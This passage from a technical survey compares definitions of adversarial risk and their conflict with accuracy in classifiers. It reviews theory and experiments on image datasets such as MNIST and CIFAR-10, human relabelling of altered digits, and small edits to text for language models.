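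They found a similar pattern in image networks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 80%. With very small training sets, adversarial training could instead raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. These experiments are consistent with the theory but don't show that networks lose accuracy for the same reason.

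### The same task with a different reference

Because the labels in this task are noisy, R^E needs a reference classifier. If the reference is the Bayes classifier, that classifier has R^E = 0 at every budget, so the most accurate rule is also the most robust. When the adversary shifts the weak features, the reference answer usually changes from y to −y, and under R^E a classifier is then right to change its output. The rule that uses only x_1 has an R^E of 99.4% because its output does not depend on the weak features.

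This resolves the conflict only if the correct label changes with the input, as when thousands of a patient's measurements move slightly towards the healthy range because the patient has recovered. But if a spammer adjusts the wording of a message, the message is still spam. The Bayes classifier accepts it only because, before the attack, most messages like it were legitimate. Using the Bayes classifier as the reference here would count accepting the spam as correct.

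### Counting only changes that keep the label

Suggala and colleagues propose a definition that uses a reference classifier g but ignores every change that alters its answer. The adversarial risk of h is

Pr over x from D [ h(x) = g(x), and some z in B_ρ(x) has g(z) = g(x) and h(z) ≠ g(x) ].

Mistakes on unaltered inputs don't count, because ordinary error already covers them. Any failure under this definition is also a failure under R^E and R^C with g as the truth, so the new risk is never higher than either.

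A constant classifier has zero adversarial risk under this definition, so Suggala and colleagues minimise the ordinary error plus a weight w times the adversarial risk. They prove that if g is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser is also a Bayes classifier for any w ≥ 0. This is because g has the lowest possible ordinary error, and its adversarial risk is zero because it never disagrees with itself.

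The table applies the definitions to the spam example, with the Bayes classifier as the reference and x_1 rounded to its sign.

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (1 − R^C) | R^E | Risk under the new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 alone | 95% | 95% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 99.7% | 0 |

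The third row shows that ordinary training may not be enough even when there is no conflict. Averaging the weak features is almost as accurate as the Bayes classifier, but for 95% of inputs an adversary can fool the average without changing the Bayes classifier's answer. Suggala and colleagues prove similar results for linear classifiers. For example, tiny weights on many irrelevant features can raise the adversarial risk to 95% or more while adding at most two percentage points to the ordinary error. If the data vary in only a few directions, gradient descent can also find a Bayes classifier that is this fragile. The random starting weights in the other directions don't affect the training loss, so training leaves them unchanged and an adversary can exploit them.

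The new definition excludes one kind of error that R^E counts. In the car-hire example, the hypothesis that checks only the licence box still accepts a driver whose insurance has lapsed. The lapse changes the correct answer, so the new definition doesn't count this error as a failure.

Like R^E, the new definition needs the reference answer at every altered input. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the reference or replacing it with a network already trained on plenty of related data. For images, they treat human vision as the reference and assume it is also the Bayes classifier, since people supply the labels. If the reference is not a Bayes classifier, robustness and accuracy conflict again, because a large weight w pulls the learner towards the reference and away from the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

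They also determine when the usual R^C does not conflict with accuracy. If some Bayes classifier keeps the same output throughout the ball around almost every input, adding R^C to the training objective still leads to a Bayes classifier. If none does, a large enough weight on R^C leads to a classifier that is not Bayes. They tested this on two squares in the plane, separated by a gap of 2, where each point had its square's majority label with probability 70%. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept the lowest possible error, 30%, at budgets up to 1. At larger budgets, the error could rise if the weight on robustness was large.

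### A radius that varies with the input

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the required robustness should vary across inputs. They developed the idea a year earlier in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, which illustrates it with four points in the plane. On the left, a point with label 0 lies at height 0.9 and a point with label 1 at height 1.1. On the right, the heights are 0.9 and 2. The left-hand pair limits any uniform budget to 0.1, and at that budget a horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal. But this boundary passes within 0.1 of the lower right-hand point, even though there is room for a much wider margin there.

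Setting a uniform budget too high is worse, because a constant classifier can then minimise R^C, as in the three-bit parity example. Chowdhury and Urner show that a budget only slightly too large can cause this.

Their alternative, the adaptive robust loss, is 1 at a labelled input (x, y) if either of the following holds, and 0 otherwise:

- h(x) ≠ y.
- h changes its output somewhere in the largest ball around x on which a reference predictor is constant.

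The reference is a Bayes classifier, which can output anything where data never occur, so Chowdhury and Urner define a margin-canonical Bayes predictor that gives each point outside the data the label of the nearer class. In the earlier example with inputs at 1 and 2 (label 0) and at 6 and 7 (label 1), its boundary is at 4. A hypothesis must then be constant up to a distance of 2 from the inputs at 2 and 6, and up to 3 from those at 1 and 7. A threshold at 4.5 has R^C = 0 at a budget of 1, but an adaptive loss of 1/2, because it is too close to the inputs at 6 and 7.

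The reference predictor always satisfies the robustness requirement it defines, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error and robustness doesn't conflict with accuracy. This also removes the conflict for parities. When every string can occur, flipping some bit of any input x changes the value of a non-constant parity, so the required ball contains only x and the adaptive loss is the ordinary error.

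In the spam example, the rule that uses only x_1 now does badly, with an adaptive loss of about 99% when measured in Euclidean distance. Its output changes when x_1 crosses zero, which is at a distance of 1 from every input, while the reference usually stays constant over a larger distance. The rule is still the better choice for a spam filter that must withstand an adversary.

Labelling by the nearer class also assumes that the nearer class is the correct one. In the earlier example with three copies of one bit, it produces the majority vote, which is wrong on the input 100 if only the first bit determines the truth. Where there are no data, the adaptive loss therefore favours the answer that would be right if the input were a corrupted data point.

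### Estimating the adaptive loss

A learner doesn't know the reference predictor, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the sample. They set each example's radius to a fixed fraction of its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap. For the four points on the line, a fraction of one half gives radii of 2.5, 2, 2 and 2.5, and the balls of the two classes meet at 4.

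The estimated loss of h is the share of examples for which h mislabels at least one point in the ball around the example. Checking a whole ball can be hard, so the test uses random points from it. Adding such points to the training data, each with the label of its ball's centre, is a form of data augmentation.

A single mislabelled example makes the estimated radii of nearby examples too small, and sparse data make the radii too large. For example, suppose the true label changes from 0 to 1 at 4 and inputs can occur anywhere on the line, but the only examples are at 3.9 and 7. The ball around 3.9 then reaches 5.45, so the augmentation gives label 0 to points between 4 and 5.45, whose true label is 1.

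With enough data, this error disappears, at least for one simple learner. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the ordinary error of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the augmented data approaches zero when labels are deterministic. The sample size their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose 5% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the reference boundary, each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the tolerances for error and for failure are both 5%. Their formula gives about 265,000 examples for two features and 9 × 10^21 for ten. The theorem does not bound the adaptive loss.

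The experiments trained small neural networks on five synthetic and six real data sets, using a fraction of two thirds, which is above the safe limit of one half. Compared with no augmentation and several fixed radii, adaptive augmentation had the lowest ordinary error, or tied for it, on ten of the eleven data sets. It had the lowest adaptive loss on six. On one synthetic set, the ordinary error was 21% without augmentation, 10% with the best fixed radius and 4% with adaptive augmentation. The real data sets are small tables, such as iris measurements, so these results provide little evidence about images.

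When the distribution is known, a simpler way to check whether a uniform budget is safe is to calculate the fraction of inputs within distance ρ of the reference boundary. If that fraction is at most 1%, the classifier with the lowest R^C at budget ρ has an ordinary error within one percentage point of the minimum. With deterministic labels, this classifier also agrees with the reference on at least 99% of inputs, but with noisy labels it can disagree with the reference on half the inputs even though their errors are almost equal.

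### How far apart image classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in image classification. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest one from a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which consists of photographs in broad groups such as dogs and birds.

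| Data set | Usual budget ρ | 2ρ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than 2ρ once Yang and colleagues leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images (three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN).

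If the classes are more than 2ρ apart, a classifier that chooses the nearer class has R^C = 0, as in the example on the line. Yang and colleagues point out that the task from Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because x_1 is noisy and normal variables can take any value. They conclude that the loss of accuracy in image networks comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

The measurements alone are not enough to establish this. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the spam task and measured them the same way. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 30 times 2ρ. The sample would pass the test, although no accurate classifier for that task is robust. In high dimensions, examples can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap heavily. Yang and colleagues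 acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while their measurements cover only samples. They reply that close images must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, but the conflict in the spam task does not depend on close pairs.

Their training results are better evidence. An adversarially trained network reached about 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% on the test images, which means that much of the shortfall came from poor generalisation. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to a training method that penalises changes of prediction near each input. Ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. The two could not have risen together if the network had already been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off.

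People recognise photographs despite tiny changes, which is further evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. So a classifier as robust as a person may not match the ordinary accuracy of the best networks.

Distances between existing images also don't show whether the true label stays the same throughout each ball. For digits, that depends on how people label the altered images.

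### How much accuracy a small budget costs

Overlapping classes do not always create a conflict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* covers the case of two round normal clouds with centres at μ and −μ, variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary who can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the Bayes classifier and the classifier with the lowest R^C are

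sign(x·μ − q/2) and sign(x·μ(1 − ρ/|μ|) − q/2),

when ρ is less than |μ|. Here q = ln((1 − π)/π), and π is the share of inputs in the cloud around μ. With equally common classes q is 0, so the two classifiers are the same. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, |μ| = 2 and ρ = 1, switching to the robust classifier raises the ordinary error from 1.2% to 1.9% and lowers R^C from 8.7% to 7.0%. The conflict is far milder than in the spam task, where the adversary can cover the whole distance between the class centres in the weak features.

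Two papers from autumn 2026 also use the same radius for every input and study how the loss of accuracy changes as the radius shrinks. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow any classifier and assume continuous densities and a Bayes boundary at which one class clearly overtakes the other. Any classifier that minimizes R^C then has a boundary within a constant times ρ of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ρ if it has corners.

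An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ρ^{1/(n+2)} for n features. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this is close to 1 for any realistic budget, so the bound was useless for images. The new rates don't have this problem, although their constants can still grow with n. The theorem may require as many as 1/ρ^{3n} examples when learning from a finite sample.

Morris and colleagues attribute the conflict in earlier work to restricted classes such as linear classifiers. But the proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a richer class would not remove the conflict there. The two results are compatible because the theorem by Morris and colleagues concerns small budgets and continuous densities, whereas x_1 in the spam task takes only two values.

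Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's R^C with the lowest possible ordinary error. The difference is at most the sum of the classifier's excess ordinary error and its prediction-change risk, and at least half that sum. In the spam task, the Bayes classifier has no excess ordinary error but a prediction-change risk of 99.4%. The rule that reads x_1 has an excess ordinary error of about 5% and no prediction-change risk.

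Zhang and colleagues use the same choice to explain why some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable even for a learner that knows the distribution. Suppose the most likely label changes on an interval of width s and then changes back, and its probability there exceeds one half by roughly s. A classifier that ignores the switch adds ordinary error of order s², while one that follows it adds prediction-change risk of order ρ. Ignoring the switch therefore adds less risk when s is below about √ρ, which is 0.1 for a budget ρ of 0.01.

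The total increase in error depends on how smoothly the label probabilities vary and on how much of the data has nearly even odds. In favourable cases it is proportional to ρ, and in others it shrinks more slowly as ρ decreases, for example as ρ^{3/4}. Zhang and colleagues also derive the best achievable R^C when excess ordinary error is capped. At some budgets, no learner can achieve the best possible rates for both ordinary error and R^C.

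### Whether the versions of R^C agree

These results define R^C in slightly different ways, and the differences can matter when inputs are continuous. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog show that the set of inputs from which an adversary can reach an error can be so irregular that its probability is undefined in the standard theory, even when the classifier's decision region is well behaved. They fix the definition by assigning probabilities to more sets. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the Lebesgue measurable sets are enough. These are the sets covered by the usual extension of length and volume.

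Some papers avoid the problem by including every input whose distance from an error region is at most ρ. This can include inputs from which the adversary cannot reach an error. For example, if a classifier errs only on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the input −ρ is counted because its distance from that region is ρ, but an adversary who starts there can get no further than 0, which is classified correctly. Pydi and Jog prove that this version gives the same risk as the original when both classes have probability densities. Other papers describe the adversary as a function that moves each input, or as a shift of the whole distribution in which no input moves further than ρ. These versions also agree with the original for the 0-1 loss under mild conditions. For other losses, the proof that all the versions agree requires a continuity condition on the loss. None of these results apply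 to R^E, which Pydi and Jog do not consider.

They also show that, in n-dimensional space, the lowest achievable R^C is the same whether the classifier or the adversary commits to a strategy first. In the spam task, for example, an adversary who moves first can use half the budget to subtract ηy from every weak feature, which gives each one mean zero whatever the label. Only x_1 then carries any information, so no classifier can be right more than 95% of the time. A classifier that moves first can reach the same 95% against any adversary with this budget by using x_1 alone.

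## Handwritten digits: certified models that keep the wrong answer

MNIST digits with different labels lie far apart, so a network can keep its output constant across much of the space between the classes without misclassifying any digit in the data. But some images in that space look like a different digit to a person. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images and asked people to label them. Robustly trained networks often kept the original digit's label when people chose a new one.

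### Two kinds of adversarial example

Both kinds of adversarial example start from an image x that the network labels correctly. In a sensitivity-based example, a change within the budget alters the network's output. In an invariance-based example, a change within the budget makes people see a different digit, but the network's output stays the same. An image that people can't label as any digit goes into a "garbage class" and does not count as invariance-based. This is one way to deal with images in the ball that have no true label.

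If people's labels serve as the truth c, R^C counts every sensitivity-based example and no invariance-based one. R^E counts every invariance-based example, but it counts a sensitivity-based one only if the network's new answer differs from the label people give the changed image. The car-hire rule that ignores the insurance box fails on invariance-based examples.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the constant classifier as the extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work. No change to the input alters this classifier's output, so it misses every change in the true label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "over-robustness" for the same fault in classifiers that label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations.

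### Turning one digit into another

The algorithm altered digits without using any of the networks under test. To change as few pixels as possible, it searched the training digits of other classes for the one closest to the original, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried copying only some of them to the original, since removing one stroke can be enough to turn an 8 into a 3. A generative model scored how convincing each candidate was. The successful images differed from the originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average.

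For a second set of images, the algorithm could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It moved each original as far towards a digit of another class as this limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

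| Permitted change | Relabelled, automated | Relabelled, handmade |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% | not reported |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that, of 100 images, 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, although its table also has 55%. The difference between 37% and 88% matters more, because it shows that the automated method missed many digits that a person could change within the same limit.

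### Robust networks agreed with people less often

The next table gives two scores for each of six networks. The first is accuracy under ordinary attack, counting the original label as correct, as in R^C. The second is agreement with people on the automated images that people relabelled.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, 25 pixels | Agreement, few pixels | Accuracy under attack, up to 0.4 | Agreement, up to 0.4 |
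|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
| Analysis by synthesis (ABS) | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, Euclidean distance 2 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |

Binary ABS was the only one of the six with much robustness to changes of 0.4, and it agreed with people least often on those images. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that this happens because it rounds pixels to black or white. A black pixel stays below 0.5 when 0.4 is added, so it still rounds to black. Someone can draw grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and the network will receive the same rounded image as before.

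The percentages come from few images. People relabelled 37 of the automated images at 0.4, so 8% agreement means agreement on three images. The comparison also depends on the undefended network. In the 2019 version, that network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel images, fewer than ABS did, and on none of the images with changes of up to 0.3.

Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed are more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture for budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, even for budgets below 0.1. Training for 0.2 left the network only 6% accurate against ordinary attacks of 0.3, but already made it worse at detecting changed digits at that distance. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same decline in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023),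 using 100 handmade images from the 2020 study. Adversarial training for changes of up to 0.3 lowered their network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published such a defence for MNIST and proved that, for at least 87% of the test images, their network outputs the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its R^C on the test set is therefore at most 13%.

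The results on the altered digits were consistent with the proof. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated images at 0.4. But people had given many of those images a new label, and the network's label matched theirs on only 63% of the images, according to the results section of the 2020 paper (the introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, the labels matched 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

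A network certified to output the original label throughout a ball must be wrong at every point in the ball where the true label is different. If the handmade sample is typical, 88% of test images have such a point within 0.4. The certificate covers at least 87% of test images, so at least 75% would fall into both groups, and the network's R^E would be at least 75%. Certifying more images at the same radius would raise this lower bound.

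This counts against the network only if people's reading of the altered image is the right answer. If the original label is the right answer, as with the smudged cheque, the certified network did very well and the people were wrong. Tramèr and colleagues want a classifier to agree with people on any image people can label, which suits a system that has to read whatever is on the page.

### Why no single radius works

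A smaller radius avoids some of these errors but allows others. For a given image, let r be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. Many changes larger than r leave the digit the same, such as moving it a few pixels to the left.

- If the training budget is below r, training does nothing to stop the network from misreading the shifted digit.
- If the budget is above r, training penalises the network for recognising the new digit.

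The value of r also varies from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Photographs have the same problem. In one of their examples, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry changed the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 23.2, while a barely visible perturbation changed it by 24.3.

Tramèr and colleagues call this conflict a fundamental trade-off. It applies to training with a fixed distance and radius, since a classifier whose labels always matched people's would make neither kind of error.

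A better distance could in principle remove the conflict. A distance is aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Constructing such a distance is provably as hard as the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance, a learner could keep one example of each digit and label any new image by the nearest example, which would always be correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

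The proof sets a very high standard, because an aligned distance has to rank every label-preserving change below every label-changing one. A robustness test only needs the changes it includes to keep the label, so it can leave out many harmless ones.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this more modest kind in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They note that ordinary robust accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness", which is the difference between R^C and R^E. Their measure depends on a change's direction as well as its size. A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, the measure divides how far the change moves the image along that direction by the distance to the class boundary, then takes the largest result. Since nobody knows the true boundary, the practical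 version estimates the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, heavy noise, blur and compression score low on this measure, while changes that turn one object into another score high. Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive radius also uses examples from other classes, but it is the same in every direction.

### Features that are too robust

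An over-robust network still does well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by adapting a task from Tsipras and colleagues. The first feature, x_1, is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second feature, x_2, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large. But in the collected data, x_2 matches the label 99% of the time, because whoever prepared the data removed most of the unusual cases.

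Suppose the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.99. That is enough to reverse x_1 but not x_2. Ignoring a little label noise that the full model includes, the scores are:

| Rule | Ordinary error | R^C | R^E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x_1 (the truth) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign of x_2 | 1% | 1% | 1 |

A learner that minimises R^C therefore picks the feature that only happens to match the label, because the adversary cannot change it. Testing on data prepared in the same way would not reveal the mistake. MNIST offers such features because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it is a weak one in handwriting generally, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect it.

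If the designer knows that a feature should not matter, varying it at random during training keeps it from helping the model predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that slightly rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel changes alone, but at large perturbation budgets they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

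Rauter and colleagues trained directly on altered digits with new labels. The algorithm that generated the digits often labelled them wrongly, and training an undefended network on its labels cut accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. So ten people labelled 500 altered digits instead. The researchers then trained a network on these and on ordinary attacks at the same time.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Agreement with people on changed digits |
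|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the 500 labels recovered more than half of the lost agreement, but the model did ten points worse on ordinary attacks. Some of that drop may be unavoidable at this budget, because ordinary attacks keep the original label even where people would see a new digit. Each of the last two columns is based on 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

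### People's labels for attacked photographs

The digit experiments used small images and let each pixel change by up to 0.4, about 13 times the 8/255 limit usual for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. They expected the same conflict on other data once networks became robust enough.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network, which set a new record, withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high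 confidence. They found 727 of the images invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most of the people chose the same class as the network instead of the original one. R^C counts these as failures, but if people's labels are the truth, the network's new answer was correct. In the rest, people could not clearly see any object of the original class. Leaving out all the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%.

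If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that the same researchers predicted for networks from trends in model size and data. A perfect score on the benchmark may therefore be impossible for both people and networks.

All three human labellers belonged to the research team, which is a clear weakness. Blurry originals explain only part of the result, because the labellers' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. The attacks searched only for images on which the network's label changed, so they could not find images on which people's labels changed but the network's stayed the same. The corrected score therefore removes some false alarms from R^C but does not measure R^E. Even so, the 280 images are a reason to qualify Gourdeau's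 suggestion that small changes to CIFAR-10 images don't change the true label.

Two smaller checks from 2025 of whether attacks change what people see had different results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an attack of at most 8/255 made a network classify a house as a road, and that a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes agreed with the network on such images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns that fooled some networks. They were over 93% accurate at every level of difficulty, so the original label was still right. The patterns were plainly visible and the changes to the house were small, which again shows that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on meaning.

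### Images outside the ball

Two studies from 2026 drop the limit on the size of the change. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while the attacked network still gave the correct label with nearly full confidence. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. Adversarial training did not help. People see no object in many of these images, so they are not invariance-based examples in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. The direct evidence from people is thin, since Borji's pilot had only five participants.

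In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet networks trained to withstand changes of 4/255. They generated 1,008 images that people could label and on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for instance about whether an image showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

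Each network agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it. A majority vote of the other people who saw the same image predicted each person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average agreement over the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image gave opposite answers and a person's choice always matched exactly one of them. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others did, but none did.

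Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, although a sample of 17 could reveal only a strong relationship. Reznik and colleagues did not test undefended networks, so their results do not show whether robust training had made these networks agree with people more or less often.

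## Language models: small edits that keep the right answer and small edits that change it

Turning one handwritten digit into another within a pixel limit took a purpose-built algorithm or a person with an image editor, but in text, changing one word is often enough to change the right answer. For example, the answer to "A baker sold 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon. How many loaves is that?" is 21. Adding that four of the loaves had seeds leaves the answer at 21, but changing the question to "How many more did the baker sell in the morning?" makes it 3.

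A language model should keep its answer after the first edit and change it after the second. R^C and R^E give the same result for the first edit because the correct answer stays the same. The second edit changes the correct answer from 21 to 3, so a model that still answers 21 counts as robust under R^C but not under R^E. Researchers who test language models rarely use these terms, so matching their tests to the two definitions requires interpretation.

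### Contrast sets

Test questions often reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. In one reading-comprehension dataset, the most common answer to "how many" questions was 2, so a model could answer some correctly without reading the passage. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy in which experts make small edits to an existing test item, without testing the edits against a model. These edits usually change the correct answer. The edited items form a contrast set around the original.

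One test item pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats" or "similarly coloured" to "differently coloured" makes the sentence false. A model that checks only whether animals face each other will label all four versions true.

Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of the points in a ball around the original, each with its own true label. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every member right, including the original. This applies the exact-in-the-ball test to a handful of points. One mistake means the item counts towards R^E, but a perfect score does not show that the item is safe, because the experts wrote only a few of its neighbours.

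The models they tested in 2020 are now outdated. A classifier of film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones, while the researchers scored about 94% on samples of both. The model for the photograph task fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. A grammar parser was even less consistent. It had to decide whether "with" belongs to "talks", as in "demanded talks with local US commanders", or to "demanded", as in "demanded talks with great urgency". It got both versions right only 17.3% of the time, so it rarely changed its choice when the sentence changed.

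Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial example keeps the true label unchanged. This matches the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under R^E, any contrast item that a model gets wrong is also an adversarial example.

### What a ball means for text

The number of changed characters or words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning, and rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Gardner and colleagues therefore relied on expert judgement to decide what counts as close.

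Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, built explicit balls from word lists. The first ball around a sentence contains every version made by replacing any number of its words with listed near-synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has four substitutes, the ball holds 5^10 versions, or about 9.8 million. A second ball contains the versions with a single word replaced by its antonym. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. Obstinate failures are the text counterpart of the invariance-based examples in images.

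Neither list is reliable. "Competition" is a listed synonym of "race", but "race" doesn't mean "competition" in "the whole race of human kind". If "great" is changed to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out", the speaker still recommends going out.

Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, in three ways:

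| Training | Accuracy on unaltered sentences | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 37% | 57% |
| With random synonyms | 84% | 11% | 63% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 85% | 26% | 34% |

Training for constancy made the model more obstinate, as Tramèr and colleagues had found with digits. The third method teaches the model to represent a sentence as similar to its synonym version and different from its antonym version. It reduced both kinds of failure compared with ordinary training, but the test antonyms came from the same kind of list as the training antonyms.

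### Edits that should leave the answer alone

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests constancy on 677 pairs of grade-school mathematics problems. The edits replace the characters' names or rewrite a number, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". For a problem q with answer a* and an edited version q′, a model f flips if

f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*.

Like R^C, this scores the edited problem against the original answer, but it leaves out problems the model already gets wrong and tries one edit per pair instead of searching a ball.

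An irrelevant clause, like the one about seeds, is a harder test, but it changes several things at once. It lengthens the problem, adds a number, and may look like an instruction to subtract. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects with filler text. When the model reasoned step by step, filler that repeated the clause's number in a descriptive context lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the irrelevant clause lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without digits made no detectable difference, so the added length did little or no harm. About half of the drop came from how the model interpreted the clause.

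### Edits that should change the answer

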